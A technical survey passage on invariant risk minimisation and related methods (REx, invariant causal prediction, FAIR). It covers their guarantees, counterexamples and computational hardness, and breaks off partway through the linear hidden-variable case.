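# Invariant risk minimisation with hidden variables: what is proved and what fails in the non-linear case

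## Invariant prediction, its objective and what a guarantee must show

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a model on data from several sources so that it stays accurate in conditions absent from the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with an example about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error on such pictures by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a sandy beach.

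The training data may contain evidence of the mistake. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on pasture in the first country and 90% in the second. The link between grass and the label "cow" then differs between the two collections, while the link between the animal's shape and the label stays the same. Each collection is an *environment*, meaning a labelled source of data with its own distribution. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the environments and minimises the average loss over all the pictures. Pooling hides the difference between the environments because the merged data show only one overall rate of cows on grass.

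A photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel is "the shape of a cow" or "grass". Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore describe the data in terms of hidden variables, quantities that nobody observes and from which the picture arises:

$$x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

The observed input is $x$, and $f$ is the *observation map*. The *invariant features* $z_c$, such as the animal's shape, have the same joint distribution with the label $y$ in every environment. The *environmental features* $z_e$, such as the background, have a distribution that may change between environments. The learner receives $x$, $y$ and the name of the environment, but never $z_c$ or $z_e$. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that $f$ is injective, meaning that different hidden values always give different inputs, so recovering the hidden variables is possible in principle.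 Many papers call $z_e$ "spurious" features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because when the label causes a feature, the correlation between them is not spurious.

### Risk in the worst environment

Write $R^e(g)$ for the *risk* of a predictor $g$ in environment $e$, that is, its expected loss there. The aim of invariant prediction is a small *worst-case risk*,

$$R^{\text{worst}}(g) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(g),$$

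where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that could occur. The learner has data from only $E$ of them, the training set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. A good deal depends on what one admits into $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$: no method can cope with arbitrary change, so every theorem in this field restricts the set somehow.

A regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the aim. It has two observed inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of the target and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The least-squares coefficient on $X_1$ alone is exactly 1 in both environments, while the coefficient on $X_2$ alone is about 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second.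 A regression on both inputs puts most of the weight on $X_2$ (0.909 and 0.952), because $X_2$ tracks $Y$ with less noise than $X_1$ does.

ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives $X_2$ a coefficient of about 0.94. If an outside influence sets $X_2$ to one million in a new environment, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000. Because the outside influence could be arbitrarily large, any linear rule that puts weight on $X_2$ has infinite worst-case risk, and $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only rule with finite worst-case risk.

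Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the largest risk among the training environments, instead of the average, changes little. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and in this example using $X_2$ lowers every such average.

### The IRM problem and its penalised forms

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. The *featurizer* $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a final classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction (the name "classifier" is customary even in regression). Training then solves

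$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The symbol $w \circ \Phi$ means "apply $\Phi$, then $w$". The sum on the left is the ERM objective. In the constraint, $\bar{w}$ ranges over all classifiers that could be applied to the same features, and $\arg\min$ is the set of those with the lowest risk in environment $e$. The constraint thus requires one classifier that is optimal in every training environment, and a pair $(\Phi, w)$ that meets it exactly is *feasible*. The problem has two levels because testing a single candidate $\Phi$ involves $E$ minimisations, one per training environment.

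In the regression example, the constraint works as intended. The featurizer that passes on $X_1$ alone is feasible with $w = 1$. Featurizers that pass on $X_2$, either alone or with $X_1$, are infeasible because the optimal coefficients differ between the two environments.

Two-level problems of this kind are very hard to solve with a neural network, so in practice a penalty takes the place of the constraint. At the minimum of a smooth risk the gradient is zero, and the squared length of the gradient can therefore serve as a measure of how far $w$ is from optimal. *Penalised IRM* reads

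$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big],$$

where $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the coefficients of $w$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM. As Rosenfeld and colleagues note, letting $\lambda$ go to infinity restores the constraint, provided that the risk is convex in $w$.

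Arjovsky and colleagues first considered a more obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and each environment's own best classifier, but rejected it. With the featurizer $(X_1, cX_2)$, training should bring $c$ to zero. As $c$ shrinks, however, the best coefficient on the second feature grows without limit to compensate, and so does the distance. The gradient, which they penalised instead, needs no matrix inversion and varies smoothly with $c$.

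One loophole remained. If one multiplies all the features by a small number $\gamma$ and divides $w$ by $\gamma$, the predictions stay the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing $w$ at the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction. The result is *IRMv1*, the version that people actually train:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

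The derivative at $w = 1.0$ measures whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down could lower the risk in environment $e$. This is a much narrower test than the original constraint, which compares $w$ with every other classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, using a scalar $w$ loses nothing compared with using a longer vector of linear coefficients. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives simple cases in which predictors pass the narrow test but violate the full constraint.

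*Risk extrapolation* (REx) is the best-known alternative. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise the variance of the risks across the training environments:

$$\min_{g} \ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(g) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big( \{ R^e(g) : e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}} \} \big).$$

The constant $\beta \ge 0$ plays the role of $\lambda$. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) presents both methods as a training loss plus a penalty computed across environments, but the penalties measure different things. In the regression example, the desirable rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has risk 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the noise in $Y$ differs. REx penalises that rule and IRM does not. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report poor results for REx when noise levels vary.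 REx has the advantage when the distribution of the inputs shifts but the relation between input and label does not. A representation that keeps the whole input then satisfies the IRM constraint, so the constraint removes nothing, whereas REx still pushes the model to do better where its risk is high.

### Three things that can be invariant

"Invariant" can refer to at least three conditions on the featurizer, and a theorem about one may not hold for the others.

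Much of the older work on domain adaptation (the transfer of a model to a known new source of data) requires the distribution of the features, $p(\Phi(x))$, to be the same in every environment. This can fail even in easy problems. Suppose that class 1 makes up half the examples in the source environment and nine tenths in the target, and nothing else changes. If the features have the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses them must assign class 1 equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore assigns class 1 to half the target examples, and can get at most 60% of the target right, whereas simple training on the source would have transferred well. Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 20%, which looks like a slip. A refinement matches the distribution of the features within each class, $p(\Phi(x) \mid y)$, but they show that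 it too rejects useful features when the mix of inputs changes.

IRM concerns the mean label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)]$. For the squared loss and the usual classification losses, the best unrestricted classifier is a function of this mean, and the IRM constraint amounts to the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of training environments $e, e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. The last few words matter. Where two environments never produce the same feature value, the condition is empty, and a flexible enough featurizer can arrange for that to happen.

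The strictest condition requires the whole distribution of the label given the features, $p(y \mid \Phi(x))$, to be the same in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues group REx and several other successors of IRM under this condition. In the regression example, the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments, but the variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so $X_1$ meets the condition on the mean but not this one. The two conditions are equivalent when the label takes only two values, because the mean then determines the probabilities. Even when the strictest condition holds, the risks can differ between environments, because risk also depends on how often each feature value occurs. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) assumes only an invariant conditional mean, on the ground that the various invariant-learning methods share this premise.

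### What a theorem may claim

Results about IRM are called "guarantees", but they vary widely in strength. The weakest establish that the desired predictor is feasible. Rosenfeld and colleagues define this *optimal invariant predictor* as the one that recovers all of $z_c$, ignores $z_e$, and applies the best classifier to what it recovers. They prove that it is a stationary point of the IRM problem and its successors, but immediately call such a result "misleading".

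A featurizer that outputs the same constant for every input shows why. Kamath and colleagues study a simplified problem in which the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the input is two signs. The first sign represents shape and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The second represents colour and agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in a test environment. The table gives the loss (half the squared error) of three predictors.

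| Predictor | What it uses | Meets the IRM constraint | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant zero | nothing | yes | 0.5 |
| Useful invariant predictor | shape | yes | 0.375 |
| ERM | shape and colour | no | 0.985 |

A constant feature carries no information, so the best prediction from it is the average label, which is zero in every environment. The same classifier is therefore optimal in every environment, and the constraint holds exactly. The loss is also 0.5 in every environment, so the REx penalty is zero. The constant predictor also does better than ERM in the test environment. Proving that a model satisfies the constraint, or that it is invariant across all environments, therefore doesn't show that it uses the image.

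The constant featurizer satisfies the full constraint here because the average label is the same in every environment. If the averages differed, no single constant prediction would be optimal in all of them. But Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a featurizer that always outputs zero would still pass if the classifier were purely linear, with no intercept, because every classifier would then predict zero and tie for best.

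The training risk, the other half of the objective, normally keeps IRM away from the constant. But it also favours colour, since colour helps in both training environments. IRM can therefore work only if the constraint excludes every featurizer that lets environmental features through. The corresponding, considerably stronger claim is that *every* feasible solution on the training environments remains invariant on all environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. This cannot hold without assumptions that tie the unseen environments to the seen ones. Kamath and colleagues observe that adding one unrelated environment to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is enough to make the claim false. Theorems of this type usually require a minimum number of training environments that differ enough from one another.

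Even if the claim holds, the best feasible solution on the training data does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. Kamath and colleagues construct a counterexample with two inputs, where the mean label is $0.3X_1$ given the first and $0.3X_2$ given the second, in every environment. Either input alone supports an invariant predictor, but the two together do not. The predictor based on $X_1$ has loss 0.47 everywhere. The one based on $X_2$ has loss $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ that distinguishes the environments. If all the training environments have negative $\theta$, IRM selects the predictor based on $X_2$, whose loss rises towards 0.50 in the worst environment, no better than predicting zero. Because the label takes only two values, its whole distribution given $X_2$ is invariant, not just its mean, and IRM still selects the wrong predictor.

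Worst-case optimality therefore needs its own proof, which must specify the environments it covers. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) proves that, over a specified set of possible distributions and after a monotone recalibration of the output, the linear combination of latent factors with the smallest worst-case squared error is the one that uses only the invariant factors, with their invariant coefficients. The proposition identifies the best predictor in this class but doesn't show that a given training objective will find it.

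All of this assumes that each environment's distribution is known exactly, as if it supplied unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, to study the objectives themselves. A guarantee for finite data must account for random variation in the samples, which makes every correlation, including the invariant ones, differ slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues consider it extremely likely that no predictor then satisfies the constraint exactly.

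Finally, a theorem may establish that training finds the solution, not just that the solution exists. Arjovsky and colleagues do not claim this, and they warn that the penalised problem is non-convex even for linear predictors under the squared loss. The predictors that satisfy the constraint form several disconnected pieces, one containing the zero predictor, so the outcome can depend on where training starts.

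### The gap in 2020

When Rosenfeld and colleagues surveyed work on invariant prediction in 2020, the firm results covered linear and non-linear regression where the learner at least partly observes the relevant variables or has other information about them. Methods from causal inference can then identify all or some of the invariant features. The new deep-learning objectives instead addressed inputs that are a non-linear function of entirely hidden variables, and they came "with few formal guarantees".

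Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem for hidden variables, but *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that it applies only when both the featurizer and the final classifier are linear. The theorem's model of the data also has a linear observation map. For the non-linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each additional environment would remove one degree of freedom from the set of feasible featurizers until only the invariant ones remained. They report that they could neither formulate a suitable condition on the environments nor prove that it usually holds. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks lead to the causal mechanism of the label if the causes of the label are among the observed inputs, which is not the case when the inputs are pixels.

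In a conference talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues called the existing theorem for IRM "more of a motivation than a justification". They give conditions under which IRM succeeds or fails when $f$ is linear. For non-linear $f$, they show that there is a predictor that scores almost the same as the optimal invariant predictor on the penalised IRM objective in training, but fails in sufficiently different environments. They did not supply a working alternative, and closed by asking what the correct formulation of invariant prediction would be when the observations are complex, non-linear functions of hidden variables.

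## Guarantees when the causal variables are observed

The oldest and strongest guarantees for invariant prediction apply to tabular data in which each candidate cause of the target has its own measured column. Choosing features then means choosing a subset of the $p$ columns, and a method can in principle check all $2^p$ subsets. If the table includes every direct cause of the target, one of these subsets is the set of direct causes, which has the invariance that IRM is designed to find.

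If outside influences change the distribution of the other variables but not the mechanism that produces $Y$ from its direct causes, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same. Haavelmo described this property in econometrics in 1944 under the name "autonomy". The distribution of $Y$ given only some of its direct causes, or given a set of indirect causes, may change.

### Invariant causal prediction

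Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this property in reverse: they test for invariance in order to find causes. Their linear version assumes that some set of columns $S^*$ satisfies

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e_{S^*}\,\beta^* + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$, with noise $\varepsilon^e$ that is independent of $X^e_{S^*}$ and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the columns themselves may change arbitrarily. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy the assumption if no intervention acts on $Y$ itself and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

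*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) then takes three steps:

1. For each subset $S$ of the columns, test the hypothesis that the regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in all environments. The test must have level $\alpha$, meaning that it rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Output the intersection $\hat{S}$ of the subsets kept.

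The theorem states that

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the output thus contains only true causes with probability at least 95%. If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so every column in the intersection belongs to $S^*$. The test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The procedure runs $2^p$ tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because the conclusion depends only on the test of $S^*$. The user also does not need to know which variables the interventions changed.

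Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One fits the regression to the data from every environment except $e$ and checks whether its errors on $e$ are larger than expected by chance. The other fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. This version is faster but only approximate.

The guarantee is one-sided, because the empty set also satisfies it. With a single environment, ICP returns the empty set (up to the error rate of the test) because there are no other environments to compare. Adding environments never shrinks the set of causes that ICP could find with unlimited data, but that set may remain smaller than $S^*$.

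A three-column example from Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, shows how this happens. In both environments $X_1$ is standard normal and $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_0$. The other two columns are effects of $Y$, and their mechanisms change:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{environment 1:}\quad & X_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}Y + \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_2, & X_3 &= \tfrac{2}{3}Y + \tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_3,\\
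\text{environment 2:}\quad & X_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\varepsilon_2, & X_3 &= \tfrac{1}{4}Y + \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\,\varepsilon_3.
\end{aligned}$$

All the $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. The only cause is $X_1$. With unlimited data, the eight regressions have these coefficients:

| Columns used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
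| none | – | – | yes |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| $X_2$ | 1.33 | 1 | no |
| $X_3$ | 1.33 | 0.5 | no |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.67, 0.67 | no |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.93, 0.27 | no |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.93, 0.27 | no |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.11, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.18 | no |

The set $\{X_1\}$ passes, but so does the empty set, because $Y$ has variance 2 in both environments. The intersection is therefore empty, and ICP identifies no causes. If $X_1$ instead has variance 4 in the second environment, the variance of $Y$ there rises to 5 and the empty set fails. $\{X_1\}$ still passes, with coefficient 1 and noise variance 1, and the other six sets still fail, so ICP returns $\{X_1\}$. In this example, ICP can find the cause only if the environments disturb the cause as well as its effects.

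### Non-linear relations and the price of a test

Nothing in the proof requires a linear relation, only a valid test. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, therefore replace the hypothesis about regression coefficients with a conditional independence,

$$Y \perp e \mid X_S,$$

where $e$ is now the name of the environment, treated as a random variable. The hypothesis is that once one knows the columns in $S$, the environment carries no further information about $Y$. It holds for the direct causes if the environment neither affects $Y$ directly nor is an effect of it, again with no hidden variables.

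If one keeps the linear test when the relations are curved, ICP can go wrong in a way that its guarantee was meant to exclude. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a case in which the environment shifts $X_1$, and

$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 + \eta_Y, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + \eta_2,$$

with independent Gaussian noises of equal variance. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + \eta_Y + \eta_2$, and therefore

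$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_Y - \eta_2).$$

The last term is independent of both columns, since the sum and the difference of two Gaussian variables with equal variance are independent. A linear regression on both $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore looks perfectly invariant. A linear regression on $X_1$ alone does not, because a straight line fitted to a curve changes with the range of $X_1$. Linear ICP therefore accepts only $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and wrongly identifies $X_2$, an effect, as a cause. A test that allowed for curvature would also accept $\{X_1\}$, so the intersection of the accepted sets would exclude $X_2$.

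Such a test is hard to construct. When $X_S$ is continuous, almost no value occurs twice, so a test has to compare examples with similar values and assume that the relation is smooth enough for this. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that some such assumption is unavoidable, because no useful test of conditional independence has the stated error rate for every possible distribution. In the non-linear case, the theorem's $1-\alpha$ guarantee therefore depends on the test's assumptions being true.

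Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests. One predicts $Y$ from $X_S$ with and without the environment label and checks whether the label improves the prediction. Another predicts the environment from $X_S$ with and without $Y$. A third, which was quite robust across their simulations, fits a single non-linear model to the pooled data and compares the distribution of its residuals between environments. All six assume that $Y$ depends on $X_S$ in some simple way, and several also need additive noise. If the fitted model is biased, a test may reject the true set more often than $\alpha$ allows. Power, the ability to reject false sets, was also hard to achieve once $Y$ had more than two direct causes.

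Their application to fertility rates did not identify any single variable as a cause. There were nine candidate causes, including infant mortality, under-five mortality and income per head, and the continents served as environments. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the test accepted three sets. One contains only under-five mortality, and the other two contain infant mortality together with various economic variables. Their intersection is empty, mainly because the two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can replace the other.

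Heinze-Deml and colleagues recover some information with *defining sets*, the smallest sets that share at least one variable with every accepted set. The two mortality rates form a defining set. If the assumptions hold, at least one of the two is a direct cause with probability at least 90%, but the data do not determine which.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues also combined the confidence intervals of all accepted models to predict how fertility changed between 1973 and 2008 on a continent left out of the fitting. Their nominal 80% intervals contained the true change for 88% of countries, compared with 61% for those from a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used all the columns. So the extra width of the causal intervals was justified here. But the analysis assumes that a continent influences fertility only through the nine columns, an assumption they call debatable.

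### A neural-network estimator with a convergence rate

ICP estimates which columns are causes. If the aim is prediction, one could instead search directly for the most accurate invariant predictor, as IRM does. Gu, Fang and colleagues use neural networks to do this for tabular data in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), and prove that the estimate converges. They assume only that the mean of $Y$ given the true columns, $m^*(X_{S^*})$, is the same in all environments, so the noise may differ between them.

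Their method, FAIR (Focused Adversarial Invariance Regularization), trains a predictor $g$ against one test function $f^{(e)}$ per environment:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{f^{(e)}}\ \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Y-g(X)\big)^2\Big] + \gamma \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(Y-g(X)\big) f^{(e)}(X) - \tfrac{1}{2} f^{(e)}(X)^2\Big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $f^{(e)}$ is adjusted to match whatever is still predictable in the residual $Y - g(X)$, under one restriction: $f^{(e)}$ may use only the columns that $g$ uses. Write $S_g$ for these columns. The best choice of $f^{(e)}$ is the difference between $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_{S_g}]$ and $g$, and inserting it turns the penalty into

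$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{e} \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(g(X) - \mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X_{S_g}]\big)^2\Big].$$

The FAIR penalty is zero exactly when $g$ is the conditional mean of the outcome given the columns it uses, in every environment. For the squared loss, IRMv1 tests whether the residual is orthogonal only to $g(X)$, whereas FAIR tests whether it is orthogonal to all functions of the chosen columns.

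The method can single out $m^*$ only if the environments differ enough. The heterogeneity condition of Gu and colleagues applies to every set $S$ for which adding $S$ to $S^*$ would change the pooled regression function, and so bias the answer. For each such $S$, the mean of $Y$ given $X_S$ must differ between at least two environments, at values of $X_S$ that occur in both. If this fails for some $S$, then $S$ also predicts $Y$ invariantly, and the data provide no evidence against it.

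ICP needs a stronger condition than this, because it also has to rule out sets that merely omit a cause. In the first version of the three-column example, adding the empty set to $\{X_1\}$ changes nothing, so FAIR's condition places no requirement on the empty set. It does require each set containing $X_2$ or $X_3$ to vary, and the table shows that each one does. FAIR can therefore identify $\{X_1\}$ where ICP returned nothing. This is because FAIR's training loss is lower with $X_1$ than with no columns, whereas ICP intersects sets regardless of their accuracy.

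The convergence theorem requires bounded columns, a target without heavy tails, and a large enough $\gamma$. The threshold for $\gamma$ is eight times the largest ratio between the squared bias that a set of columns would cause and the amount by which the set's predictions vary across environments. A set that misleads badly but varies little thus calls for a heavy penalty. Once the number $n$ of examples per environment is large enough, the error satisfies

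$$\|\hat{g} - m^*\|_2 \lesssim n^{-s/(2s+1)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, with probability close to 1. Here $s$ measures how easy $m^*$ is to learn. If one builds $m^*$ up from simpler functions, $s$ is the smoothness of the hardest of them divided by the number of its inputs. For a hardest part with three inputs and a bounded second derivative, $s = 2/3$ and the error falls like $n^{-2/7}$. A regression given the true columns in advance would attain the same rate, and the relations between $Y$ and its effects can be far more complicated than $m^*$ without slowing it down. Two environments can be enough.

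So non-linearity by itself does not rule out a guarantee, even for neural networks. But the error in the theorem is an average over the training distribution, so the theorem does not establish how $\hat{g}$ behaves at input values not covered by the training data.

The columns that FAIR finds need not be causes of $Y$ either. If no environment changes the mechanism of some effect of $Y$, that effect predicts $Y$ invariantly and FAIR keeps it. For causal models without hidden variables, and under a condition that excludes coincidental cancellations, Gu and colleagues show that FAIR finds exactly the direct causes of $Y$, the direct effects of $Y$ that no intervention reaches (directly or through another effect of $Y$), and the other causes of those effects. They call these columns "pragmatic direct causes". The predictor remains valid in a new environment if the only variables that change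 there also changed during training.

In training, each column is multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the gates along with the networks, and the gates are gradually pushed towards 0 or 1. Gu and colleagues tested the method on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure that contains a light source, two rotating polarising filters and several sensors. The target was an infrared sensor behind the filters. Five of the eleven candidate columns are direct causes: the three colour intensities of the source and the angles of the two filters.

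With 1,000 measurements from each of two environments, FAIR recovered the five causes, though some runs selected a wrong set. Its linear version missed the two angles, which act through a squared cosine. Non-linear ICP selected no variables. FAIR was therefore more useful here than non-linear ICP, although its guarantee about false causes is weaker.

### Why the search is hard

The convergence theorem applies to the exact solution of the minimax problem and does not show that training reaches it. Gu and colleagues report that training was unstable in their simulations. ICP avoids this problem by trying every subset of columns, but this is feasible only for tables with few columns, because 15 columns give 32,768 subsets and 70 give about $10^{21}$.

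Gu and colleagues (2025) prove that no algorithm can remove this obstacle in general unless P = NP. Their result holds even when there are only two environments, all relations are linear, and the algorithm is given the exact covariances among the columns and between each column and $Y$, so there is no sampling error. The problem is to decide whether any non-empty set of columns has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. This is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that this is impossible.

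The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a search for an invariant set. The problem in 3SAT is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all $k$ clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "$v_1$ is true or $v_2$ is false or $v_5$ is true". Seven of the eight combinations of truth values for the three alternatives satisfy a given clause. Gu and colleagues create a column for each of these $7k$ combinations, plus one extra column.

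In the first environment, the columns are uncorrelated and each has covariance 1 with $Y$, so every selected column gets coefficient 1 regardless of which others are selected. The second environment adds correlations between any two combinations that contradict each other or belong to the same clause. There, the selected columns all get coefficient 1 only if they are the extra column and exactly one combination per clause, with no contradictions, and such a selection encodes a satisfying assignment.

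The translation preserves the number of solutions, so a 3SAT instance with at most one satisfying assignment becomes a table with at most one non-empty invariant set. The heterogeneity condition holds in such a table. The problem therefore remains hard even when the answer is identifiable, although the proof for this case uses a randomised translation. Approximating an invariant solution to within a relative error of $1/(20p)$ is also hard, because such an approximation would be enough to solve 3SAT.

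This is worse than in sparse regression, where one looks for a few relevant columns among many. Finding the best subset is hard there too, but penalising the absolute size of the coefficients quickly gives reasonable predictions. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even this for invariant prediction. Their result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out fast methods for tables with a helpful structure.

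They propose such a method. For each column $j$, it considers all sets of at most $k$ columns that contain $j$ ($k$ is now a limit that the user chooses). It finds the set whose predictions vary least between environments and records the amount of variation as a weight $w_k(j)$. The method then minimises the pooled squared error plus the penalty

$$\gamma \sum_{j} w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

If every true column belongs to some invariant set of at most $k$ columns, the true columns have weight zero. A large enough $\gamma$ then removes all the misleading columns and leaves the correct coefficients. The amount of computation grows quickly with $k$ but is manageable for $k = 1$ or $2$.

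In the three-column example with $k = 1$, the weights are 0, 1/6 and 5/12 (Gu and colleagues print 1/4 for the last, apparently a slip), and the solution is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ for $\gamma \geq 3.5$. Smaller values of $\gamma$ leave some weight on the effects, which helps prediction if the new environment resembles the old ones. The gain on share prices was modest. In the worst of four later periods, the method explained on average 13% of the variance for one property company and 5% for another, while most competing methods did worse than a constant prediction.

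### What breaks when the variables are hidden

All these results assume that every important variable is observed. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) gives an example where one is not. A model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and from stylistic features of the image, such as its text and orientation. The style depends on the hospital department, which nobody recorded, and departments can change their style habits. In the paper's causal graph, using either the X-ray or the style makes the prediction depend on those habits, so the only invariant subset is the empty one. A stable predictor that uses the X-ray does exist, but it is not a regression on any subset of the observed variables, and computing it requires knowing the graph. ICP would return the empty set here, which is safe but uninformative.

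When the data are pixels, none of the relevant variables has its own column. A cow can stand anywhere in the picture, and any group of pixels large enough to show its shape also shows some of the background, so none of the $2^p$ subsets of pixels corresponds to the invariant features $z_c$. The proof for ICP relies on the test accepting $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but here none of the subsets is $S^*$.

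FAIR fails at the same point. A predictor that recognises shape needs nearly all the pixels, so the test functions may use the same pixels, including those that show grass. Because grass helps predict the residual, the penalty falls on the predictor we want.

The test functions could instead depend only on the learned features $\Phi(x)$. This removes the defect and leads back to IRM's original problem, where any function of $x$ is a candidate feature. There are infinitely many such functions, so a method cannot test them one by one. A featurizer can also blend shape and background in any proportion, or treat different regions of the input differently, whereas FAIR's theory covers only featurizers that keep or drop each column whole. Since invariance alone does not identify hidden causes, a theorem about them has to restrict the observation map, the featurizer or the environments in some other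 way.

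## Hidden variables with a linear observation map

A linear observation map is the simplest restriction that makes a guarantee possible. Each column of the input is then a weighted sum of hidden variables, and some matrix recovers the hidden variables from the input. The learner does not know this matrix, but a linear featurizer can go wrong only in a limited number of directions, and one can count how many environments are needed to rule them all out.

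### The Gaussian model

Rosenfeld and colleagues do this count for a model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, in every environment. Given the label, the hidden variables are

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have mean $\mu_c$ in one class and $-\mu_c$ in the other, with the same variance in both classes and all environments. The $d_e$ environmental features likewise have means $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, but $\mu_e$ and their variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. In a new environment $\mu_e$ may point the opposite way, so a feature that used to indicate one class indicates the other. Giving the two classes opposite means only simplifies the algebra.

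The model does not require the label to cause the features, although the formulas are written that way. The log-odds of $y$ are a linear function of $z_c$ with the same coefficients in every environment, so $z_c$ could equally well cause $y$, with $y$ following a logistic regression on $z_c$.

When the observation map $f$ is linear and injective, every linear featurizer has the form

$$\Phi(x) = A z_c + B z_e$$

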